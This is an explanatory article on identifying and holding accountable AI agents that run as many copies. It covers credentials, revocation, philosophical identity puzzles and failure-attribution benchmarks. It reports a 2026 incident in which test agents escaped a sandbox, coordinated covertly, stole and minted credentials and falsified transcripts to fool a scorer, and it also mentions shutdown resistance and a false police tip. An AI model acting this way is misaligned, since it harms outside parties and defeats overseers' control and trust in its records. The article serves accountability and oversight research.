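# Attributing responsibility to AI agents that run as many copies

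## What it means to identify, hold to account and revoke an agent with many copies

An AI agent is software that uses a trained model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. It may read web pages, write messages, run code and spend money. Most rules about who answers for an action assume a single actor in one place that can still be found later, such as a person or a registered company. But the same AI agent can run on hundreds of machines at once, start helpers to do part of the work, and leave nothing running when the job ends. Attributing responsibility to it means working out which part of it acted, which human or organisation answers for it, and how to take away its authority everywhere it runs.

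### A purchasing agent with seventeen copies

Suppose a furniture maker hires a software firm to run a purchasing agent for it, instead of paying a clerk to buy supplies. At nine one morning the agent starts as a single process, reads the shopping list and begins to email suppliers. At ten, because the list is too long for one process, it starts 17 copies of itself across three data centres, gives each a share of the list, and keeps running as coordinator. At 10:40 copy 11 orders €48,000 worth of laptops for delivery to an address that nobody at the furniture maker knows. It attaches an approval in the finance director's name that the director never gave. By noon the work is over and all 18 processes have ended.

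*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens its argument with a story in which a home assistant spawns 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies bring in models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the household has been using a defence contractor's network.

In the laptop case, the furniture maker is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The software firm is the *operator*, which runs the agent. One company can be both. A separate AI developer trained the model and may never learn about the laptop case.

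The developer's product is the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a file that does nothing until a computer runs it, and any number of computers can run the same file. One running use, with its own context and memory, is an *instance*, and there are 18 here. A *copy* is an instance that starts from the same weights, instructions or memory as another, though it need not share all three. Copy 11 began with all three, including the full record of the coordinator's first hour, but the operator could have built an agent that passes on far less.

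A *subagent* is an instance that another agent starts to do part of its task. All 17 copies are subagents too. If the coordinator had started an instance of a cheaper model from another developer to compare prices, that instance would be a subagent but not a copy. The *swarm* is every instance working on the shared task, and it would include the one comparing prices.

### Keys, credentials and revocation

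The laptop dealer sees only a message from the agent, and it needs some reason to believe that the sender is allowed to spend the furniture maker's money.

The usual tool is a *key pair*, two long numbers that a program generates together. The holder keeps one secret and publishes the other. The holder's software uses the secret key and the exact text of a message to compute a signature, which is another number. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. For a well-chosen key of adequate length, nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret key from the public one. A valid signature is therefore good evidence that something with access to the secret key signed the text, but it is not evidence of what signed it.

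A public key is only a number, so somebody has to vouch for it. A *credential* is a signed statement about its holder. Here, the furniture maker states that whoever controls this key may place orders on the firm's behalf, up to €50,000 each, until 31 December. Certificates and tokens are kinds of credential. The dealer is the *relying party*, the one who checks a credential before dealing with its holder. A careful dealer checks the furniture maker's signature and the expiry date, then asks the agent to sign a fresh random number with the matching secret key, and looks up whether the furniture maker has withdrawn the credential. Some tokens don't require the random-number check and work for anyone who presents them, like a cinema ticket.

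Authority often passes through several parties. The furniture maker authorises the software firm, the firm authorises the coordinator, and the coordinator authorises copy 11, each with a signed statement. The linked record of those steps is the *delegation chain*.

*Revocation* means withdrawing a credential before it expires, so that relying parties stop accepting it. The issuer either adds it to a public list or reports its status when a relying party asks, so a dealer who never checks will keep accepting it. How many instances a revocation affects depends on how the operator assigned the keys. If all 18 instances share one secret key, a single revocation covers them all, but the signature on the laptop order could have come from any of them. If each instance has its own key, the signature identifies copy 11, as long as nobody has copied that key. But revoking copy 11's credential leaves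 the other 16 copies with theirs, and the coordinator can start a replacement with a new one. Revoking the coordinator's credential would stop all the copies, provided every dealer checks the chain of credentials to the top.

Revoking a credential does not stop the copy that holds it. If the furniture maker revokes the credential at 10:45, copy 11 is still running in its data centre and can still send email and buy from any shop that accepts a card number without a credential. Only someone with control of the machine can end the process, and with three data centres that could mean three companies in three countries. The developer may be unable to help if the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published its weights, because anyone can download such a model and run or modify it outside the developer's control, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the *International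 AI Safety Report*. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of ending copy 11 but leaving its credential valid, which lets any process that obtains the secret key go on ordering laptops in its name.

### Who placed the order?

There are at least five candidates for the thing that acted, and each gives a different culprit.

| Unit | Who placed the order? | What a ban on that unit would hit |
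|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model | Everyone who uses that model, for any purpose |
| Weights plus instructions | The operator's purchasing agent | All 18 instances, and the same product at the operator's other clients |
| Instance | Copy 11 | One process, which ended at noon |
| Persistent persona | The character that copy 11 displayed at 10:40 | Every instance that displays that character, wherever it runs |
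| Swarm | All 18 instances, plus any helpers from other developers | This group, on this job |

What needs fixing depends on why copy 11 did it, and it may not be copy 11 itself. If the weights caused the behavior, the next copy may do the same for a different client. If the operator's instructions told the agent to fill every order no matter what, changing the model may not help. If only copy 11 read a web page with hidden commands in it, the other copies are probably fine.

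Philosophers have worked on the related question of what a person is talking to when talking to a language model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers answers that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasons for rejecting the alternatives. He rejects the model because it is an abstract object. Unlike an instance, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across settings for any single description of its beliefs and aims to fit. He rejects the hardware because a provider may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while a single chip handles many customers' conversations at once. "The machine that placed the order" may therefore be several machines, each also serving other customers. *Are LLMs persisting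 interlocutors* relays Chalmers's comparison with the Amazon shopping cart, which runs on hardware all over the world and is still one cart.

Providers also switch models mid-conversation, for example from a quick one to one that reasons for longer. Chalmers's preferred unit, the *thread*, continues through the switch. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a definition of a thread as a series of instances in which each one after the first receives the conversation so far as its context.

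Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models brings in a new mind. They cite work in which Claude, a model from Anthropic, had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A feature inside the model that stood for the word "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the line. The plan was in the model's stored intermediate results, not in the text. A replacement model gets only the text, so it has to compute its own intermediate results and might end the line on "habit" instead. If the operator's system swapped models at 10:39, the model that sent the order therefore need not be the one that planned the fraud (if any did), and a log of the conversation might not reveal this.

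Congdon doubts that threads have clear boundaries. He expects that if two models alternated, each generating one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the text would still make sense. That seems right, but it is more of a problem for a theory of minds than for a fraud investigator, who can still ask which conversation produced the order.

The persona, the least familiar unit on the list, has some experimental support. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and measured the models' internal activity. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters. Beckmann and Butlin then ran a small test on a conversation in which a model had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They edited only the stored internal results for the model's earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged.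 When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten without the edit and a "language model" ten times out of ten with it.

A character can emerge partway through a conversation and persist through the model's memory of its own replies. If that happened to copy 11 at 10:30, then on one view that Beckmann and Butlin consider, the individual that placed the order was new and different from the one that took the job. On another view, a single individual is present on every server where that character is active. They admit the second view is strange, because two users could tell the same character incompatible things and it would believe both. That view also requires real boundaries between characters, and the evidence for any structured space of characters comes from one study of fairly small open models. A laptop dealer would also struggle to hold a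 character to account, because detecting one reliably requires access to the model's internals, which the dealer doesn't have.

Beckmann and Butlin do not settle which unit counts as the agent, and they allow that there may be no single right answer. Pando, an aspen in Utah, is a grove of some 47,000 genetically identical trunks on one root system. Each trunk can be counted as an individual, because cutting it down leaves the rest standing, but the whole grove can also be counted as one organism. A cutting planted in another state would have the same genes but no connection to the roots, much as a stranger's instance has the same weights as the furniture maker's swarm but no connection to it. The right count depends on its purpose, since someone who wants firewood counts trunks and a geneticist counts one tree. The right unit for an AI agent may likewise depend on whether the aim is to compensate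 the dealer, repair the agent or cut off its credit.

### One agent becomes eighteen

Copying raises a harder problem for blaming the agent itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes the natural starting point that only I can be responsible for my actions. It also reports that most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century explain a person's survival by some form of psychological continuity. Roughly, a future being is you if it inherits your memories, beliefs and preferences. For humans the two ideas fit together well enough, because no one has more than one such successor.

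The purchasing agent runs as 18 copies. Suppose that at 9:30, before the split, it lied to a timber dealer by saying that a rival had quoted a lower price. At ten it copied its whole record into 17 new instances, so every copy's record now includes telling that lie. If copy 11 and copy 12 are both the agent that lied, then they are the same agent. But at 10:40 one was ordering laptops while the other was buying glue, so they seem to be two agents. If neither is the agent that lied, then that agent no longer exists, and an agent could escape responsibility for what it had done by copying itself.

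The coordinator may not have run continuously, so continuity may not be a reason to call it the original. Beckmann and Butlin explain that providers normally move a conversation to another server by feeding the transcript through the model again, which recreates almost the same internal state. A full copy can start in exactly the same way. If the provider moved the coordinator at 10:05, there is no more reason to call it the original than to call copy 11 the original.

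The philosopher David Lewis's solution is that where one person seems to divide into two, there were two all along, who shared their early life. Derek Parfit attacks this proposal in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, comparing it to the claim that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. On Lewis's account, 18 agents told the lie at 9:30 in a single statement, and each can answer for it as its own act. The problem is that the number of liars at 9:30 then depends on how many copies the coordinator makes at ten.

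Parfit also has a more exact objection to Lewis, who holds that what matters in survival is both mental continuity and identity. Call the shared early stage S and the later stages S1 and S2. Lewis's two persons are then C1, made up of S and S1, and C2, made up of S and S2. S is mentally continuous with S2 just as it is with S1, so if continuity is what matters, S2 provides what matters in C1's survival. But it cannot do so if identity is what matters, because S2 is no part of C1's life. Continuity and identity therefore cannot both be what matters. Parfit keeps continuity, and adds that the connections of memory, intention and character behind it come in degrees, which identity does not.

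Parfit was writing about survival, but his idea also applies to blame. Each copy could be responsible for the 9:30 lie to the extent that it retains the memory of the lie and the aim behind it, whether or not it is the same agent that lied. A copy made from the weights alone would retain hardly any of either.

The laptop order is different because it came after the split. Copy 12 shares a past with copy 11, but it has no memory of the order and had no part in the intention behind it, so it is hard to see how copy 12 could deserve punishment. A dealer might still sensibly refuse to trade with copy 12 until somebody finds out what went wrong, because a reason to stop trusting an agent is enough to justify revoking it, even if the agent is not guilty.

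### Six difficulties

Arbel and colleagues set aside consciousness and look for something more practical, a set of beliefs and goals coherent enough to count as one agent. They list six things that make such sets hard to find, and nearly all six arise in one morning of the purchasing agent's work.

Swarms are hard to count as agents because 18 instances on one job might share a single aim or have 18 slightly different ones. Counting is even harder when different models cooperate, since an agent from one developer may rely on helpers from three others, and it is unclear whether to count by developer, by instance or by shared goal. When an agent is copied, it is also unclear what gets copied (the weights, the instructions, the whole conversation) and which result is the original.

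Gradual replacement raises the old puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one at a time. If the furniture maker kept its agent for a year, the agent might get new weights in March and new instructions in June while its memory changed week by week. The old agent would not end and a new one begin on any particular day, yet a credential from January would still name it. Rapid creation and destruction poses the opposite problem. Some instances last for minutes and others for years, which makes it hard to write one rule for both.

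The last difficulty is that nobody can read an agent's goals directly from its weights, and its behaviour can mislead. Two instances can act alike for different reasons, or act differently in pursuit of the same goal. Arbel and colleagues make the strong claim that no one has much idea what the weights mean. The persona experiments suggest that researchers can now read and even alter some traits, but not yet in a way that would establish what goal copy 11 was pursuing.

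Some of these six problems are harder to solve than others. Good records help a lot with rapid destruction. If an operator gives each instance its own key and keeps the logs, it can show at one o'clock which process signed the order, even though the process ended at noon. Records help much less with gradual replacement, because even when all the facts are known, it may still be unclear whether the agent is the same one.

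### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. One part, *thin identity*, is a link from an AI's action to a responsible human or organisation. They compare it to the Know Your Customer rules, which require banks to establish who is behind an account. Establishing thin identity doesn't require solving most of the puzzles above. Whether copy 11 or the whole swarm caused the harm, the link should lead to the furniture maker or the software firm, so the dealer knows whom to pursue. It doesn't settle whether a court would make either of them pay.

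Identifying an agent is hard. Arbel and colleagues point out that everyone who makes or uses agents risks some liability, and so has a reason to prefer agents that are difficult to trace. New instances are also far cheaper to produce than shell companies or stolen passports.

*Thick identity* divides AI systems into lasting agents, each with coherent goals, that a court or regulator could penalize. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will also need this kind of identity, because humans cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. It raises all the puzzles about identifying an agent with many copies again, because a penalty works only if it reaches whatever has the goals. Shutting down one copy might not be a penalty at all if the other copies keep pursuing the same goal.

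Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which the research group Palisade Research told models that a computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more when told this. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. But the wording could also have led the models to imitate a science-fiction story, so the tests are weak support for any particular way of counting agents.

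Registries, court orders and login standards all raise the same three questions when an agent runs as many copies. The first is what the tool identifies, which could be weights, an instance, an account or a person. The second is who is responsible for what the copies do, and whether a victim can reach that party. The third is how a withdrawal of authority reaches every copy, including those started afterward.

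## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: tracing a group of agents to its operator

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. Unlike the laptop dealer, Hugging Face did not have a firm's name to start from.

Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, which is quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, taken between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Neither number is enough to work out how many agents were involved, since one agent can take hundreds of actions.

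OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives no total either. The best count is in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Some press coverage uses the 1,200 figure, which counts all the agents that communicated, including those that did not join the attack.

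### How the two companies matched their evidence

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, having already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the intrusion through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, but it did not know whose system it was or which model powered it. The model could have been a commercial one with its safeguards broken, or an open-weight one running on the attacker's own machines, in which case there would have been no provider to ask.

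OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had reached its data. Two days later a security tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but had no evidence yet linking it to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account on an outside service. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials.

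Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, because its investigators had seen an attacker take them. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of an OpenAI server. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

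The server name alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had taken control of that server too and OpenAI might have been another victim of an unknown attacker. The matching credentials were stronger evidence because they tied Hugging Face's intruder to files that OpenAI's agents had saved. The most direct proof came from transcripts, held only by OpenAI, of what each agent did and how it reasoned. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched about 1,300 transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

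Hugging Face knew a good deal about what had happened on its own machines. It had also retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base, and from these it worked out that the agents were probably trying to cheat on a test. But it could not tell who had started them. OpenAI could have found that out at any time, but it wasn't looking until 19 July.

Most of the attribution therefore depended on OpenAI coming forward. An operator that preferred to stay hidden could have cleaned up its network and never mentioned the credentials. Hugging Face might still have identified the operator by following the server name, and outsiders might have helped. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how, in September, outside researchers found pieces of the attack code that the agents had left on a public link-shortening service.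 One chain of links contained a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's internal server. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found.

Those links had been public for more than two months, but in mid-July nobody had a reason to look for them. The researchers scanned millions of links only after learning that OpenAI's agents had tried in June to use a product made by the researchers' start-up.

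Relying on the operator's records also requires trusting them, and some of these agents had been working on ways to falsify their transcripts. They wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read them. At least 96 transcripts show a different command from the one the agent ran. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials and easy to spot, but they can't rule out subtler ones. They also had too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information from their report. They still had far more access than outsiders usually get, but a court would want to know how it could check records supplied by the party with the most to lose.

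### The missed activity in May

OpenAI's technical report says that on 13 May an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's leaked credential to hunt for a missing file. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that the agents had done more that day, breaking into two user accounts and using them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for a way in (Reuters, relayed by 李 in *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face*). There is no evidence that they found one. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings thought they were consistent with the agents' known behaviour. OpenAI answered that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May and had told Hugging Face privately. Neither Wiedermann-Moeller nor OpenAI found that this activity was part of the July incident.

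By late June, OpenAI knew that its own agents were misbehaving on its network, but it didn't grasp what the behaviour meant. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the much larger intrusion in July if it had noticed the probing in May. That may be true, but OpenAI would also have needed to understand what the probing meant.

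李, again citing Reuters, reports another case in which OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' part in malicious activity at RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only when an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective exposed it.

### One actor or 700

The agents chose their own names, and nothing stopped them from picking new ones. The agent that started the main message board named itself PHASEONE10841, after its ExploitGym task. Another agent with the same task arrived about ten hours later and also chose a name beginning with PHASEONE. The outside investigators at first thought the word referred to a stage in a project.

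There is a fair case for treating the group as a single actor. About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model. While the second PHASEONE agent was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 agents picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Some took part in experiments likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others.

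But OpenAI had started them as separate runs with different tasks, and about 5% of them ran on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces messages in which agents complain that others ignored their requests to pause. A few agents read the board and left. One reasoned that the break-in was "clearly unethical. We won't." It would be odd to blame that agent for what the other 700 did. "Swarm" seems the right word for the group, as long as it doesn't imply that all the agents had the same goal.

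The number of agents did not affect who was responsible. OpenAI had trained both models and ran every agent, and the agents were working for nobody else, so it was the developer, operator and principal. If the 700 agents had belonged to 30 companies, someone would have had to divide the fault among them, which is much harder.

The number of agents did matter for stopping them. Many runs shared one credential for the internal server by design, so nobody could tell from the credential which run had done what. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared one from new runs and rebuilt the server. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

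Revoking credentials also achieves little once agents can issue their own. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the rebuilt server used to sign its credentials. On 19 July, agents running a third model found the key in storage, where earlier agents had left it, and used it to issue themselves a new administrator credential. The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

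OpenAI eventually targeted the research model's weights. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down every job using the model's family, though staff found one more version running on 29 July. It could do this because the model had never left the company. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale, and OpenAI has some evidence for treating it differently. In tests after the incident, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That suggests the fault was in the combination of weights and instructions. Banning the weights would fix it, but every other customer would lose the model.

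### Police, prosecutors and regulators

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After it learned that OpenAI's models were behind the breach, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. The FBI declined to comment for Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

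Schneier asked in August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the incident with the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that spread across the internet in 1988. A difference in intent weakens the comparison. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and an appeals court held in 1991 that this was enough to convict him, whether or not he meant to do damage. OpenAI maintains that its agents' actions were unintended, and Hugging Face seems to agree. A civil negligence claim would not require intent, and the warnings of May and June could count heavily against OpenAI in such a case. By mid-September, 15 state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its evidence, according to 财联社's *再添新线索* (2026).

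European regulators don't need to prove a crime to act against a provider. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can't act even when the operator is known.

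### A false tip in Philadelphia

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed a smaller incident that took longer to surface. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

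The Anthropic case should have been much easier to trace, because Anthropic was running the model itself and had no need to compare evidence with another company. Yet OpenAI acknowledged its agents just eight days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. This may be because Hugging Face knew about the intrusion and announced it, which gave OpenAI a report to compare with its own evidence. In the Anthropic case, the police had no reason to look for an AI developer because the false tip looked like any other, so the search could start only when somebody at Anthropic read the records.

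### What an identifier would have changed

A registry proposed partly in response to the Hugging Face incident would require every agent to carry a credential naming its operator. If such a credential had appeared in Hugging Face's logs on 13 July, the company could have phoned OpenAI that afternoon. But the agents would have had to present it, and they got in with other people's credentials, including 14 that belonged to Hugging Face users. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes much of the damage to exposed credentials and recommends the usual remedies, such as limiting each credential's permissions and lifespan. The agents would have found it harder to omit a label that OpenAI's network attached to outgoing traffic, but they sent much of their traffic through other people's machines, where the label could easily have been lost.

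Identifiers would have been more useful inside OpenAI, where a separate credential for each run could have shown staff much sooner which agents were using the server to reach the internet. Staff would still have had to decide to stop the test, and in June they let it continue even though they had enough information to stop it.

An identifier might have worked well in Philadelphia, since sending a tip does not require breaking in. If the message had carried Anthropic's name, an officer could have reported it the same day. But a tip line that accepts anonymous tips can't require an identifier, and someone would still have had to find the message in the spam folder.

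## Working out which copy caused a failure

Suppose the software firm behind the purchasing agent provides a complete log of what all 18 copies read, wrote and did. The log will show that copy 11 sent the laptop order, but it may not show which copy was at fault, because copy 11 could have been working from a supplier list that copy 4 got wrong or an instruction that the coordinator garbled.

### The Who&When benchmark

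Researchers call this problem *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer practical questions by searching the web, reading files and so on. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, each a small team of agents built for one question, and their runs last at most ten steps. People designed the remaining system, Magentic-One, which supplied 58 of the runs, some as long as 130 steps.

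An error counts as *decisive* if correcting that one action and letting the run continue from there would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, only the earliest is decisive. So if copy 4 put a fake supplier on the list and copy 11 failed to check it, copy 4's error is the decisive one, though a court might well blame copy 11's failure to check.

Three experts assigned the labels by reading the logs and judging what would have happened, and nobody reran the systems to test those labels. The work took about 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the three discussed those until they agreed.

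Zhang and colleagues then had language models, mainly GPT-4o, do the same job in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it picked which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this with the chosen half until one step remained.

Reading everything at once was the best method for naming the agent, with 53.5% correct on average, but it found the right step only about 9% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. Reading one step at a time was best for naming the step, with 14.2% correct. People often quote the 53.5% and 14.2% figures together, although they come from different methods.

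### Results in 2026

These scores are now well out of date. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) had a model map which steps in each log reused the work of which earlier steps, then follow the map backwards from the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also traced errors backwards, and looked separately for loops in which agents repeated themselves. The table compares their results with the early ones. In every row, the model did not have the correct answer to the original question.

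| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Opus 5, whole log at once (Bakish and colleagues) | 67% | 46% | 50% | 22% |
| Opus 5 with a map of the log (Bakish and colleagues) | 71% | 55% | 64% | 29% |
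| GPT-4o with error tracing (Liao and colleagues) | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |

Opus 5, a newer model from Anthropic, tripled GPT-4o's step score on the short runs just by reading the same logs. Liao and colleagues got a similar gain from GPT-4o by using a better method. Their method includes hand-written rules on matters such as whether to blame the author of a plan or whoever carried it out, so part of their gain may come from matching the experts' habits.

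*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores over all 184 runs, with 72.3% for identifying the agent at fault and 52.7% for identifying the step. In one example, a browsing agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 another agent misread the table and left out *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team answered five films instead of six. The method identified step 16 as the source of the failure, as the experts had.

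Deng and colleagues did even better on part of Who&When Pro, a newer collection that *CatchBench* (2026) describes as 12,326 runs with deliberately inserted errors. They named the right agent in 85.4% of cases and the right step in 80.3%. But the same model, given the whole log at once and no special method, found the right step in 69.7% of cases there and only 17.9% on the original benchmark, so inserted errors may be easier to spot. Labels for inserted errors are also more reliable, because the experimenters know where they put them.

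Finding the step that caused a failure remains difficult even with more detailed logs. The logs in the TraceElephant benchmark also record what each agent saw before it acted. On the benchmark's two sets of runs, *ReCast* (2026) reports that the first choice of step was correct 35.7% and 27.0% of the time.

All of this concerns teams of agents with different jobs, typically only a handful per team. In the Magentic-One runs, the web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other, so a judge could score fairly well just by blaming that agent. A judge would have no such clue with seventeen copies given the same instructions. A score of 72% on Who&When therefore probably overstates how often anyone could pick the right copy out of 18.

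### Does every failure have a culprit?

Some of the missing accuracy may be due to the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts often disagreed about what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

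Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a fixed rule can get a respectable score on Who&When without using the contents of the run. Always blaming the first step is right for 16% of the short runs, and always blaming the last step is right for 12% of the long ones. Both scores are higher than GPT-4o's 2025 scores in the table.

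They also used a program to search 596 failures on a set of customer-service tasks for the first database change that put the customer's goal out of reach. Only 66 (11.1%) had one. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. The share with such a change ranged from 0% to 87%, depending on the agent and the task. This test is stricter than Who&When's, since an early mistake can lead to failure without making it inevitable. Still, an investigator may find that no step made the failure inevitable.

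Rerunning the agent gives better evidence of what caused a failure than reading its log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished log is not enough to distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They propose restoring the agent to a saved state, changing only the suspect part of its history, and letting it continue. If the software firm had saved copy 11's state at 10:35, it could restore that state with a web page containing hidden commands removed from the history, and see whether copy 11 still ordered the laptops. It should also rerun copy 11 a few times with the page left in, for comparison.

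Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested reruns from saved states, using a fixed script in place of an AI model. They restored each of 24 saved states several times. Reruns from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases, or in 20 when the simulated tools failed more often, because the saved states left out the position of the random number generator. The final result of the task never changed, and nobody has measured how much this omission would affect a real model. But an investigator who gets the same answer from five reruns of copy 11 should not assume that the original copy 11 did the same.

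### Degrees of responsibility

Even a perfect method of this kind identifies only one culprit, but many failures have several causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure responsibility in such cases. If a party's action was one of the causes of an outcome, its *degree of responsibility* is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. A party that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

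Their example is an election with 11 voters. After an 11 to 0 vote, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five others had switched, the vote would have been 6 to 5, and one more switch would have reversed it. So *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. After a 6 to 5 vote, any member of the majority could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each of the six has a degree of 1.

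These numbers don't add up to one, so a court could not use them directly to divide a €48,000 bill. The 11 voters' numbers total 11/6 in the first election, and the six winning voters' numbers total 6 in the second.

Now suppose the furniture maker has 11 copies of a checking agent vote on every large order, and all 11 approve the laptops. If the copies have the same weights, instructions and input, and the operator has removed all randomness from how they run, they will all compute the same answer. Any change to the shared weights, instructions or input that changes one vote changes all of them, so the vote can be 11 to 0 or 0 to 11 but never 6 to 5. The formula seems to give each copy 1/6, but that figure assumes five copies could change their votes while the other six didn't.

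A later version of the theory, in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), can handle this because it makes the degree of responsibility depend on which alternative situations are possible. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both back the winner. If the first voter can split the 1,000 votes evenly, the second could become decisive after that one change, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the 1,000 votes must go together, the second voter can never affect the result, so the degree is 0.

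The 11 copies are like a single voter who must cast all 11 votes the same way. There is only one decision, and the result depended on it entirely, so its degree of responsibility is 1. That responsibility belongs to the weights, instructions and input that the copies share, so it makes no sense to ask which copy was most to blame.

An attacker or a hardware fault might change a single copy's vote, which would make 6 to 5 possible after all and bring back the 1/6. The formula doesn't determine whether such events are worth considering. They seem irrelevant to an investigator who wants to know why the check failed, unless there is some sign of tampering.

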